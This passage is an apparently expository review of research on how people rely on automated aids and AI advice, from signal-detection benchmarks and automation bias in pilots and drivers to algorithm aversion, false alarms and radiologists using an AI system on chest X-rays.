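d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0.

When two judges make independent errors, the best method is to average their evidence, weighting each judge in proportion to sensitivity. The pooled sensitivity is then

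√(d′₁² + d′₂²).

A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could therefore reach a combined d′ of √13, or about 3.6. If signals occur half the time and neither the person nor the aid is biased towards yes or no, the person alone would be right in 84% of cases, the aid alone in 93%, and the ideal pair in 96%.

Shared errors also reduce the gain from combining judgments. If two judges each have a sensitivity of d′ and their errors have a correlation of r, their combined sensitivity is d′ × √(2/(1 + r)). If d′ is 2, the combined sensitivity is 2.8 when their errors are independent, 2.3 when the correlation is 0.5, and still 2 when their errors are perfectly correlated.

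An aid that answers only yes or no also conveys less information than one that reports the strength of its evidence. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions* cites an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for this case, which subtracts 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂ under the square root. For the same pair, this lowers the optimal aided d′ from 3.6 to about 3.3.

### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. On average, the dominant colour made up 52% of the image. Participants played geologists sorting a mineral, and the experimenters told them truthfully that their automated aid was right 93% of the time. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with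 the aid, and learned after every image whether the answer was correct.

The aid helped. Participants were right in about 84% of cases alone and about 90% with help. But they would have scored 93% by copying the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley compared them with seven ways of combining the two judgements:

| Method | Advantage in d′ over the participants |
|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, weighted by sensitivity (the ideal) | 1.00 |
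| Average them with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Adjust one's own criterion optimally after the aid's yes or no | 0.69 |
| Say no only when both say no | 0.46 |
| Leave every case to whichever judge is better | 0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid at random 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The participants clearly outperformed only the coin. Their sensitivity came closest to that of someone who follows the aid on a random 93% of trials, but their pattern of yes and no answers did not fit that method. The third method suggests a better explanation. When signals are as common as non-signals and a 93% accurate aid says "orange", the odds of orange are already 93 to 7, so a person should overrule the aid only if what she sees is at least 13 times likelier for a blue image. The participants moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as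 far as they should have, so they overruled the aid when their own evidence was only three or four times likelier under the other colour.

So they were giving a good machine too little weight. Bartlett and McCarley note that a different model, in which each person defers to the aid at some fixed rate, fits the data equally well. They prefer the first model because the second requires those rates to vary almost without pattern from person to person.

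In two of the experiments the aid also gave a rating of how strong its evidence was. The rating could have told people when to defer, yet they did no better with it than without it. Points for correct answers made no clear difference either. The participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort, which would be a form of satisficing. (A student sorting dots for ten Australian dollars has little reason to do otherwise.)

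The shortfall extends beyond coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it with a security task, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people comparing faces with an aid also came closest to the least efficient methods. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, calls it a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. He adds that giving the person and the aid the wrong weights can make decisions worse than if one of them had decided alone. For example, someone with a d′ of 2 who gave equal weight to an aid with a d′ of 0.5 would drop to about 1.8.

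The gap between how well people use an aid and how well they could use it can even widen as the aid improves. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that people made nearly optimal use of an aid that was close to chance and very inefficient use of a reliable one. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that people can make the best use of a nearly worthless aid simply by ignoring it. An aid that is right 60% of the time could raise a person's d′ from 2 to at most 2.06, so she loses almost nothing by ignoring it. A 96% accurate aid could raise it to about 4, so by ignoring that aid she would reach only half the d′ she could have. People still performed better in absolute terms with the more reliable aids.

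Whether following the machine is rational also depends on the user's skill. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved the performance of novices but made no measurable difference to certified screeners, who were much better to begin with. The difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

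### Measuring reliance by what it costs

These experiments measure how much people lose but don't always show why. Many studies of AI advice simply count errors. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains, researchers usually call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when she rejects correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure that records the person's answer before she sees the advice. Someone who starts with the right answer and switches to the machine's wrong one has over-relied. If her first answer matched the machine's, researchers can't tell whether she relied on it.

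Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that counting each acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance leads to contradictions. Teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little. Yet in some of the same experiments, most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which would mean that people rely on it too much. The definition also depends on hindsight. Someone who always follows a machine that is right 90% of the time will make only errors of "over-reliance", even if she cannot tell which 10% of its answers are wrong.

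They instead define reliance as how often a person follows the machine when the two disagree, and compare that person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. For example, suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The system is right in 90% of the 60 routine cases but only 25% of the 40 unusual ones. The ideal decision-maker follows it in all the routine cases and overrules it in all the unusual ones. The real person follows it in 50 routine and 20 unusual cases.

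| | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ideal use of both judgements | 84 |
| Ideal use, but following the system in 70 cases | 79 |
| What the person achieves | 66 |
| Always following the system | 64 |

She relies on the system in 70 cases when 60 would be best, but that excess explains only 5 of the 18 correct answers she loses. Guo and colleagues call this part reliance loss. She loses the other 13 because she follows the system in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments with different stakes, they divide both losses by the 20 answers that an ideal decision-maker gains over the better of the two judges alone. The reliance loss is then 25% and the discrimination loss 65%. A trainer using the conventional count would see 20 wrong answers accepted and 14 right ones rejected, and might tell her to trust the system less, which would do little good.

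Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments with older AI systems. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with the help of a system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the system too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the system was so much better than they were that always following it was close to the best possible policy. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also considering the people's opinions.

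Nearly every case in these reanalyses was unique, so the main calculation assumes the ideal decision-maker knew how each one turned out, which makes real people look worse. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held. The method also requires a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice, and enough cases with known outcomes to estimate when the machine is right. Researchers can arrange both in a laboratory, but after a real crisis they usually have only one decision, one outcome, and the operator's recollection of what she thought before the alarm.

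## What people do when a usually reliable machine is wrong

In a simulator, researchers can choose when a machine fails and see who notices. They also know exactly what the other instruments showed, which investigators of a real crisis often have to guess. In the best-known experiments on automation bias, researchers planted a few errors in a machine that otherwise worked well.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

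In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues tested pilots with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots complied. Only 25% made the same mistake when they used a traditional checklist.

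*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a later experiment with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens. In one scenario, a message reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although in a questionnaire they judged that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. When they explained their decisions afterwards, many remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

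The shutdowns alone are weak evidence of bias. Ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, while an airliner can normally land with one engine off, so shutting down the engine may have been a sensible precaution. But the pilots' own answers suggest that they acted on less evidence than they thought necessary. The false memories are also a problem for accident investigators, who often depend on an operator's account of what she checked.

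### The same task with and without an aid

People overlook things without machines too, so to find out how many errors an aid adds, researchers have to give the same task to people who don't have one. Skitka describes such an experiment, with 80 students, in *Automation*, a report to NASA. She, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as "Does Automation Bias Decision-making?", the title quoted in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

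Each student flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. The student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 map and gauge events in all. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the events, and for six others its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenter had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

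Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the first group's accuracy as 65%, but her average implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

They nevertheless did better overall:

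| Type of event | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events for which its recommendation was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is the total minus the other two scores, and students without an aid seem to have received it automatically. Researchers counted an error on those events only if a student followed the aid's recommendation, and these students had none to follow. The aid's real benefit may therefore have been larger than five events in 100. Researchers also scored the unannounced events leniently, counting any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. That rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between 41% and 3%.

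Someone who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88. The students scored almost the same because they corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but failed on about five events that it had announced correctly.

The students did not think the aid was perfect either. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average, and they also underestimated how often its recommendations were correct. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. The results for perceived reliability are harder to interpret. Skitka writes that students who considered the aid more reliable made fewer errors, but going by the labels in her table, errors were rarer among those who thought the aid failed often.

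### Steady reliability and changing reliability

A machine's pattern of successes and failures also affects how well people watch it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people on a similar flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction the computer missed.

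*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults each completed twelve ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions per block. For one group, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for half of the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, the number alternated between nine and 14. When the computer missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to respond before the fault corrected itself.

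On average, the computers in both groups missed the same number of malfunctions, four or five per block. According to Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, people whose computer had constant reliability caught an average of 33% of these malfunctions, while people whose computer had varying reliability caught 82%. At those rates, both the person and the computer missed about three malfunctions per block in the constant-reliability group and fewer than one in the varying-reliability group.

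The explanation came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people often form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that repeatedly using it the same way strengthens this view. A computer that always performs the same way gives them no reason to revise it. The researchers had predicted that the two groups would start out equal and then diverge. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in every block except the first.

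People whose computer missed seven faults in every block watched it no better than people whose computer missed two. Excess trust alone does not easily explain this, because people have plenty of reason to distrust a machine that misses nearly half of all faults. When the computer stopped detecting faults altogether in the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

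The researchers had advised participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the monitoring task was automated, but had also required them to supervise the automation. Participants may therefore have missed some failures because they followed the advice to focus on the other tasks. Neville Moray's objection applies here too, since the researchers did not work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked the automation. But both groups had the same instructions, and one noticed far more failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

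### Eyes on the road

Drivers can fail to avoid an object even when they are looking straight at it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments at Volvo Cars in which drivers supervised a car that steered and braked itself very reliably. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The automation did not respond, and almost 30% of drivers hit the object.

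The researchers had explained the system's limitations to the drivers and told them they were responsible for intervening. In some conditions the car also reminded inattentive drivers to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

These drivers knew that the car could fail but apparently didn't expect it to fail at that moment. They had just watched it handle everything for half an hour, and a driver who sees an obstacle and assumes that the car is about to brake has no reason to brake herself. By the time she can see that it isn't slowing down, it may be too late. The 28% figure measures how often supervision failed, not how much the automation added to the crash rate, because it doesn't show how many drivers would have crashed in an ordinary car.

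### Three routes to the same error

A commission error looks the same from outside, whatever the person was thinking. There are at least three ways to get there:

- **Not looking.** She never consults the contrary evidence.
- **Looking without taking it in.** Her eyes pass over the evidence, or she opens the right display, but the conflict doesn't register.
- **Deferring.** She sees the conflict and decides that the machine is more likely to be right.

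To tell these apart, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening displays of the underlying readings, and the computer logged which displays they opened. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the log showed whether participants who accepted it had opened all the readings needed to refute it.

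Some people who accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis hadn't opened all the displays needed to check it. Others had opened them all and accepted it anyway. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people in this second group could have either discounted the contradictory readings or processed them inattentively, as if looking without seeing. A log of opened displays can't separate these two cases. Researchers also need evidence of whether the person noticed the conflict, such as an accurate memory of the readings, a hesitation or an attempt to resolve it. Memory is an imperfect guide, since some pilots have remembered signs of fire that didn't exist.

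Skitka instead made the evidence impossible to overlook. In three questionnaire studies, students read about a conflict between a computer and ordinary gauges, and the researchers checked that they had understood it. The students then decided what to do in 18 versions of the problem, with different figures for the reliability of each source. In the first study, with 70 students, a computer recommended shutting down one aircraft engine while the gauges pointed to the other. If people discounted gauges because a computer disagreed, they should have preferred the computer even when both were equally reliable.

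On average, the students favored neither the gauges nor the computer, scoring 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. The averages were also close to zero in studies about an overheating car (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students). Skitka concluded that the errors in the flight simulation came mainly from a failure to check.

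However, an average of zero can hide people who lean in opposite directions. In the engine study the students fell into two clusters, one moderately favouring the computer and the other the gauges. They were also in an unusually good position to judge, because they had no other tasks and knew the exact reliability of both sources, which a pilot rarely does. The studies show that a conflict in plain view need not produce automation bias, but they do not rule out that people in a busy cockpit sometimes defer to the computer.

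Students in the car and reactor studies also showed a bias toward action. When one source indicated a problem that required action and the other indicated that all was well, they tended to follow the one indicating a problem. In the reactor study, they favoured the computer by 0.36 when it recommended a shutdown and the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges indicated one. The tendency was strongest when failing to act could release radiation. In the car study, students were inclined to stop in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one.

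In the simulator experiments, the machine's wrong output usually recommended doing something when the correct instruments indicated that no action was needed. Some of what looks like deference to machines may be a preference for action. That preference can't explain why people miss problems that a machine fails to report, or why pilots shut down the wrong one of two engines, since shutting down either engine is an action.

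Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows a machine without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which she is aware of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak kind to negligence and the strong kind to an unwarranted surrender of judgement. The Volvo drivers don't fit comfortably into either category. They were looking at the evidence, so they weren't neglecting it in the usual sense, but nothing suggests that they had weighed it and judged the car more reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload left the person no opportunity to check, so the same mistake may count as automation bias on a quiet shift but not on a frantic one.

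### How people learn to trust a machine

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They say this trust depends on three kinds of information: what the machine has done so far, how it works, and why its designers built it. A new user has seen little of the machine's performance, so she relies on its reputation and on what people tell her. As she uses it, she relies more on how it has performed.

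Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can change without the other. A person may distrust a machine but still rely on it because she has no time to do anything else. Reliance also affects what she can learn about the machine, because she won't see it succeed if she never uses it and may miss its failures if she uses it without checking. Lee and See therefore describe a loop in which trust affects reliance, and the resulting experience affects trust.

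Lee and See also distinguish a person's average level of trust in a machine from the "resolution" of that trust, which is how closely it follows differences in what the machine can do. A driver whose navigation unit has long been reliable on the motorway may estimate its average accuracy better without improving the resolution of her trust, because she has learned nothing about how accurate it is in new housing estates.

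A machine's good record also makes its failures harder to recognise, even for an operator who checks its answers. Suppose a machine gives a wrong yes-or-no answer in 0.1% of cases, and an operator misreads her own instrument in 2%. If their errors are independent, there is only about a 5% chance that the machine is wrong when they disagree, so she would usually be right to assume that she had misread something. If a crisis then raises the machine's error rate to 10% without her knowledge, that chance rises to 84%. She will probably still blame herself, because that explanation has almost always been correct.

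Her reasoning would have been sound if conditions had stayed the same, so deferring is not always a sign of weak character or inattention. The students in Skitka's flight simulation don't have this excuse, because the experimenter had told them their gauges were never wrong.

How much a first failure should lower a person's trust in a machine depends on the machine's record. Under a simple textbook rule, someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate estimates it as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. A first failure after ten successes raises the estimate from 1 in 12, or about 8%, to 15%. After 1,000 successes, a first failure raises it from about 0.1% to 0.2%. The estimate roughly doubles in both cases, but the machine with the long record still looks excellent.

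People tend to react to a failure more strongly than the textbook rule suggests they should. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that failures, particularly the first, can significantly erode trust. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch likewise found that an aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more than its correct diagnoses did. This stronger reaction can be reasonable. The textbook rule assumes a constant failure rate, but a failure after 1,000 successes may be a sign that something has changed, in which case the machine's past record is no longer a good guide. If the failure was isolated, however, a person who stops using the machine because of it loses the benefit of the correct answers it would have given.

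As people use a machine that keeps working, they gradually check it less, so its first error is likely to come when they are checking least. If they notice the error, their trust may fall further than the evidence warrants. If they miss it, their trust keeps rising, because the machine appears to have succeeded again.

### Attention, trust or mental shortcut

Psychologists have offered three main explanations of these results. One is the attention model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. When a person with several tasks neglects the automated one, usually nothing bad happens, which encourages her to check it even less. On this account, both experts and beginners are susceptible.

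Mosier and Skitka explain the bias as a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's answer instead of doing their own search. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers stressed in 2000 that the bias arose from limits on thinking, not from a particular belief in the authority of machines. On the third account, people trust the machine more than its performance justifies. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this account to Parasuraman and Manzey because the pair's 2010 review describes both complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust". The accounts overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

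If people miss a machine's errors because other tasks compete for their attention, they should monitor well when they have nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants did, but *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reports automation bias in single tasks too, including interpreting heart traces and detecting cancer in medical images. Skitka's flight experiment is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The aid should have let students give more attention to the joystick, but those who had it did not track the target significantly better than the others, and they found the experiment just as difficult.

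The shortcut account can accommodate the single-task results because some checks take more work than others. Glancing at four gauges takes a second or two, so people with nothing else to do will probably do it. Checking a machine's interpretation of a heart trace may mean interpreting the whole trace oneself, in which case the machine saves no effort. According to Romeo and Conti's summary of Lyell and Coiera's review, the harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. This also fits the questionnaire studies, in which the students didn't have to search for the contrary evidence and showed no bias towards the computer.

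The shortcut account does not easily explain why people defer when they already have the evidence and don't need to search for it. In these cases, beliefs about the machine seem to matter. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in Skitka's early work, such beliefs strongly predicted whether people complied with a computer that contradicted information in front of them. When the information was harder to obtain, vigilance and effort mattered much more, and the connection with beliefs was relatively weak. So the same person might defer on one occasion because she trusts the machine and on another because checking is too much trouble.

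Excessive trust is a weaker general explanation. The students in the flight experiment underestimated how reliable their aid was and still made errors by following it, and people with a consistently poor computer monitored it as badly as people with a consistently good one. A questionnaire about reliability may not capture how much people trust a machine during a task. But if researchers instead infer trust from the behaviour they want to explain, the explanation becomes circular.

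None of the three fully explains the Volvo result. The drivers were looking at the road, and recognising the obstacle took little effort. Trust in the car clearly contributed, although "trust" may be too broad a word for the expectation that the car would brake in the next second. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, usually one that training or a new procedure could remove, when several different mechanisms can lead a person to miss what an alerting system has missed.

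### How large and how consistent the effect is

The size of the effect depends on what researchers count. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review that concentrated on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) included 74 studies. From those they could pool, they estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This increase is relative, so if clinicians would make the wrong decision in 20 cases out of 100 on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

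This effect looks smaller than the one in the flight simulation, where the rate of missed events rose from 3% to 41%. The students found those events easy without the aid, while clinicians often get hard cases wrong unaided, so bad advice can cause fewer additional errors among clinicians. The students' fourteenfold increase also applied to only six events in 100, and they performed better overall with the aid than without it.

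In the studies Goddard and colleagues reviewed, people relied on a machine more when the task was complex, the workload was high or time was short, and less when they were confident in their own decisions. Experience tended to reduce over-reliance but did not remove it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention mixed evidence on the effect of experience. In a 2023 experiment with an AI system for reading mammograms, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Among Mosier's pilots, however, those with more experience were more prone to omission errors. A long career may give people more knowledge to help them catch errors, but also more years of seeing the automation get things right.

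Romeo and Conti review more recent work, covering 35 studies and 19,774 participants. The experiments are from 2015 to April 2025, so most of the AI systems in them are now old. Romeo and Conti confirm some of the earlier findings about trust and attention. They also find that the outcome varies with people's knowledge of AI, their expertise, their style of thinking and the effort verification requires. They conclude that no single factor accounts for the effect.

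The way the review selected studies limits what it can show about how common the bias is. It searched for studies about automation bias or over-reliance and excluded preprints, conference papers and dissertations. It could therefore miss studies that tested an AI aid and found no over-reliance, because researchers may publish such results under another heading or not at all. The review also treats automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, which makes it harder to tell whether participants failed to look or looked and still deferred to the machine.

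Some experiments find little or no over-reliance on machines. Skitka's questionnaire studies found no average preference for the computer, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had only one task. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who sorted coloured dots, gave a good aid too little weight. These results are compatible with the large effects in other experiments because the conditions differ. People often judge a machine sensibly when they have few competing tasks and can easily see contrary evidence. They miss many more of its errors when they have to divide their attention, when checking is laborious, or when the machine has behaved the same way for a long time.

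Researchers who attribute automation bias to excessive trust have mostly overlooked the opposite tendency, too little trust. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that only one of the studies they discuss that take this view mentions it.

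## Rejecting good advice and weighing it wrongly

People also reject correct information from machines. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that they believed was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing. People often reject advice only in part. Someone who receives a number as advice usually moves her estimate part of the way towards it, so researchers need a measure of how far she moves it.

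### How far advice moves someone

Suppose a planner estimates that a flood will force 40 households to leave. A computer model then puts the figure at 80, and she settles on 50. Her weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (50 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.25.

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate she and the model are. Say that her typical error (the standard deviation) is 20 households and the model's is 10, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The best weight on the model is then

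20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8,

which would have taken her to 72. With a weight of w, her typical error is √((1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²).

| Weight on the model | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 |

Here, she loses very little accuracy by trusting the model completely, but a lot by trusting it too little. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model would be exactly 1, because her own estimate would add nothing to the model's.

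People also underweight advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) explain in *Algorithm appreciation* that advice from one randomly chosen person should generally get a weight of 0.5, but people usually give it 0.30 to 0.35. Someone who gives a machine's advice too little weight may therefore be overrating her own opinion rather than distrusting machines.

### Losing faith after seeing errors

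*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people distrust machines in particular. In its five experiments, 2,367 people had to bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In one experiment, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, while others saw the model's practice forecasts, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

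People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who knew nothing about its record. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model win, and they still chose it less often. The result was the same when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

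Losing some confidence was reasonable. The experimenters had described the model as sophisticated, but it missed a student's true position by 23 percentile points on average. Participants' own forecasts missed by about 27, however, and seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Their mistake was to judge the model against perfection when the alternative was a worse forecaster. (It was a cheap mistake. In the first experiment, betting on oneself cost an average of 40 cents.)

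### Preferring the machine

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm just took the average. People gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and the pattern recurred in other tasks:

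| Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone will like a potential date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, some participants learned that their advice came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 when they should have given it about 1, and the single person's advice 0.24 when they should have given it 0.5. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but underweighted its advice by a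 larger margin.

### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people had seen the machine make mistakes explains much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not, and neither had Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, which according to Logg and colleagues either preferred the model or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after feedback. But Logg and colleagues also mention a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

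Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that in the airline task, 88% of people chose an algorithm's judgement over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Expertise can make people less receptive to advice. In one experiment, 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public made forecasts on subjects such as Brexit and cyber sanctions. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, human or algorithmic. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This is worrying for anyone who wants experts to supervise machines, but the result rests on three forecasts, and the two groups differed in more than expertise.

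The evidence on how the type of task affects aversion to algorithms is less consistent. In earlier studies, people preferred friends to recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of surgery more often than a computer's. Friends may be better judges of a person's taste, so the first preference need not be a mistake. But Logg and colleagues' participants preferred algorithms even for predicting romantic attraction, so a subjective task doesn't reliably produce aversion.

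### After many false alarms

Most alarms about a rare danger can be false, so people have many chances to see a warning system make a mistake. They notice the false alarms, but not the times when the system correctly gives no alarm.

Ignoring such a system can be rational. Suppose a new operator thinks she is equally likely to have a good alarm, which is right half the time it sounds, or a poor one, which is right once in 100 times. The chance that the first alarm is real is then about 26%. If responding does a tenth as much harm as it would prevent, she should respond whenever that chance is above 10%. After two false alarms, the chance that the next one is real is 11%, and after three it is below 7%, so responding is no longer worthwhile from the fourth alarm on. She may still have a good alarm, since a good one would be wrong three times in a row in one case out of eight, but she is learning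 from the evidence as she should.

Now suppose she knew from the start that only one alarm in 100 was real, and that responding was easy enough to be worthwhile anyway. There is then a 37% chance that 100 alarms in a row will be false, so such a run gives her no good reason to stop responding. Stopping because she is tired of being wrong would be a mistake. So would continuing to ignore the alarm after a crisis has made attacks much more likely, or extending her distrust to a different alarm with a better record. Some real alarms also look false because the response prevents the harm. For example, a driver who brakes at a collision warning never finds out whether she would have crashed.

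Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that people will tend to discount a system's advice too heavily after it makes errors, because their participants lost confidence in a model over errors smaller than their own. But those were errors in numerical forecasts, and people may react differently to alarms. An operator also has options besides obeying or ignoring an alarm. If checking another instrument takes almost no effort, she should keep doing it when the alarm sounds, even long after she has stopped evacuating the building in response.

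### Radiologists and an AI system

Professionals can misuse a machine's advice even when they take it seriously. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI system's predictions added, and with both. The system was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each possible abnormality, and participants saw 50 examples of its output before they began. The system dates from 2019, and the trial's registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), gives dates in the first half of 2022, so the results reflect older technology.

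No definitive test exists for many of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. By that standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The best possible combination of a radiologist's judgement and the system's output would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

When the radiologists could see the AI system's predictions, their own probabilities were 18% closer to those predictions. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Clinical history, which the system didn't have, brought them 4% closer to the experts' verdict.

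AI help had no effect on radiologists' accuracy on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. It made radiologists more accurate when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when they had been unsure themselves. It made them less accurate when the system was unsure, or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. More information should not make people less accurate on average if they use it correctly. To find out why accuracy fell in some cases, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's answers with and without AI help for the same patient.

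### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues started from Bayes' rule and allowed for people who give the likelihood ratio or their own odds too much or too little weight:

odds with AI help = (AI system's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d.

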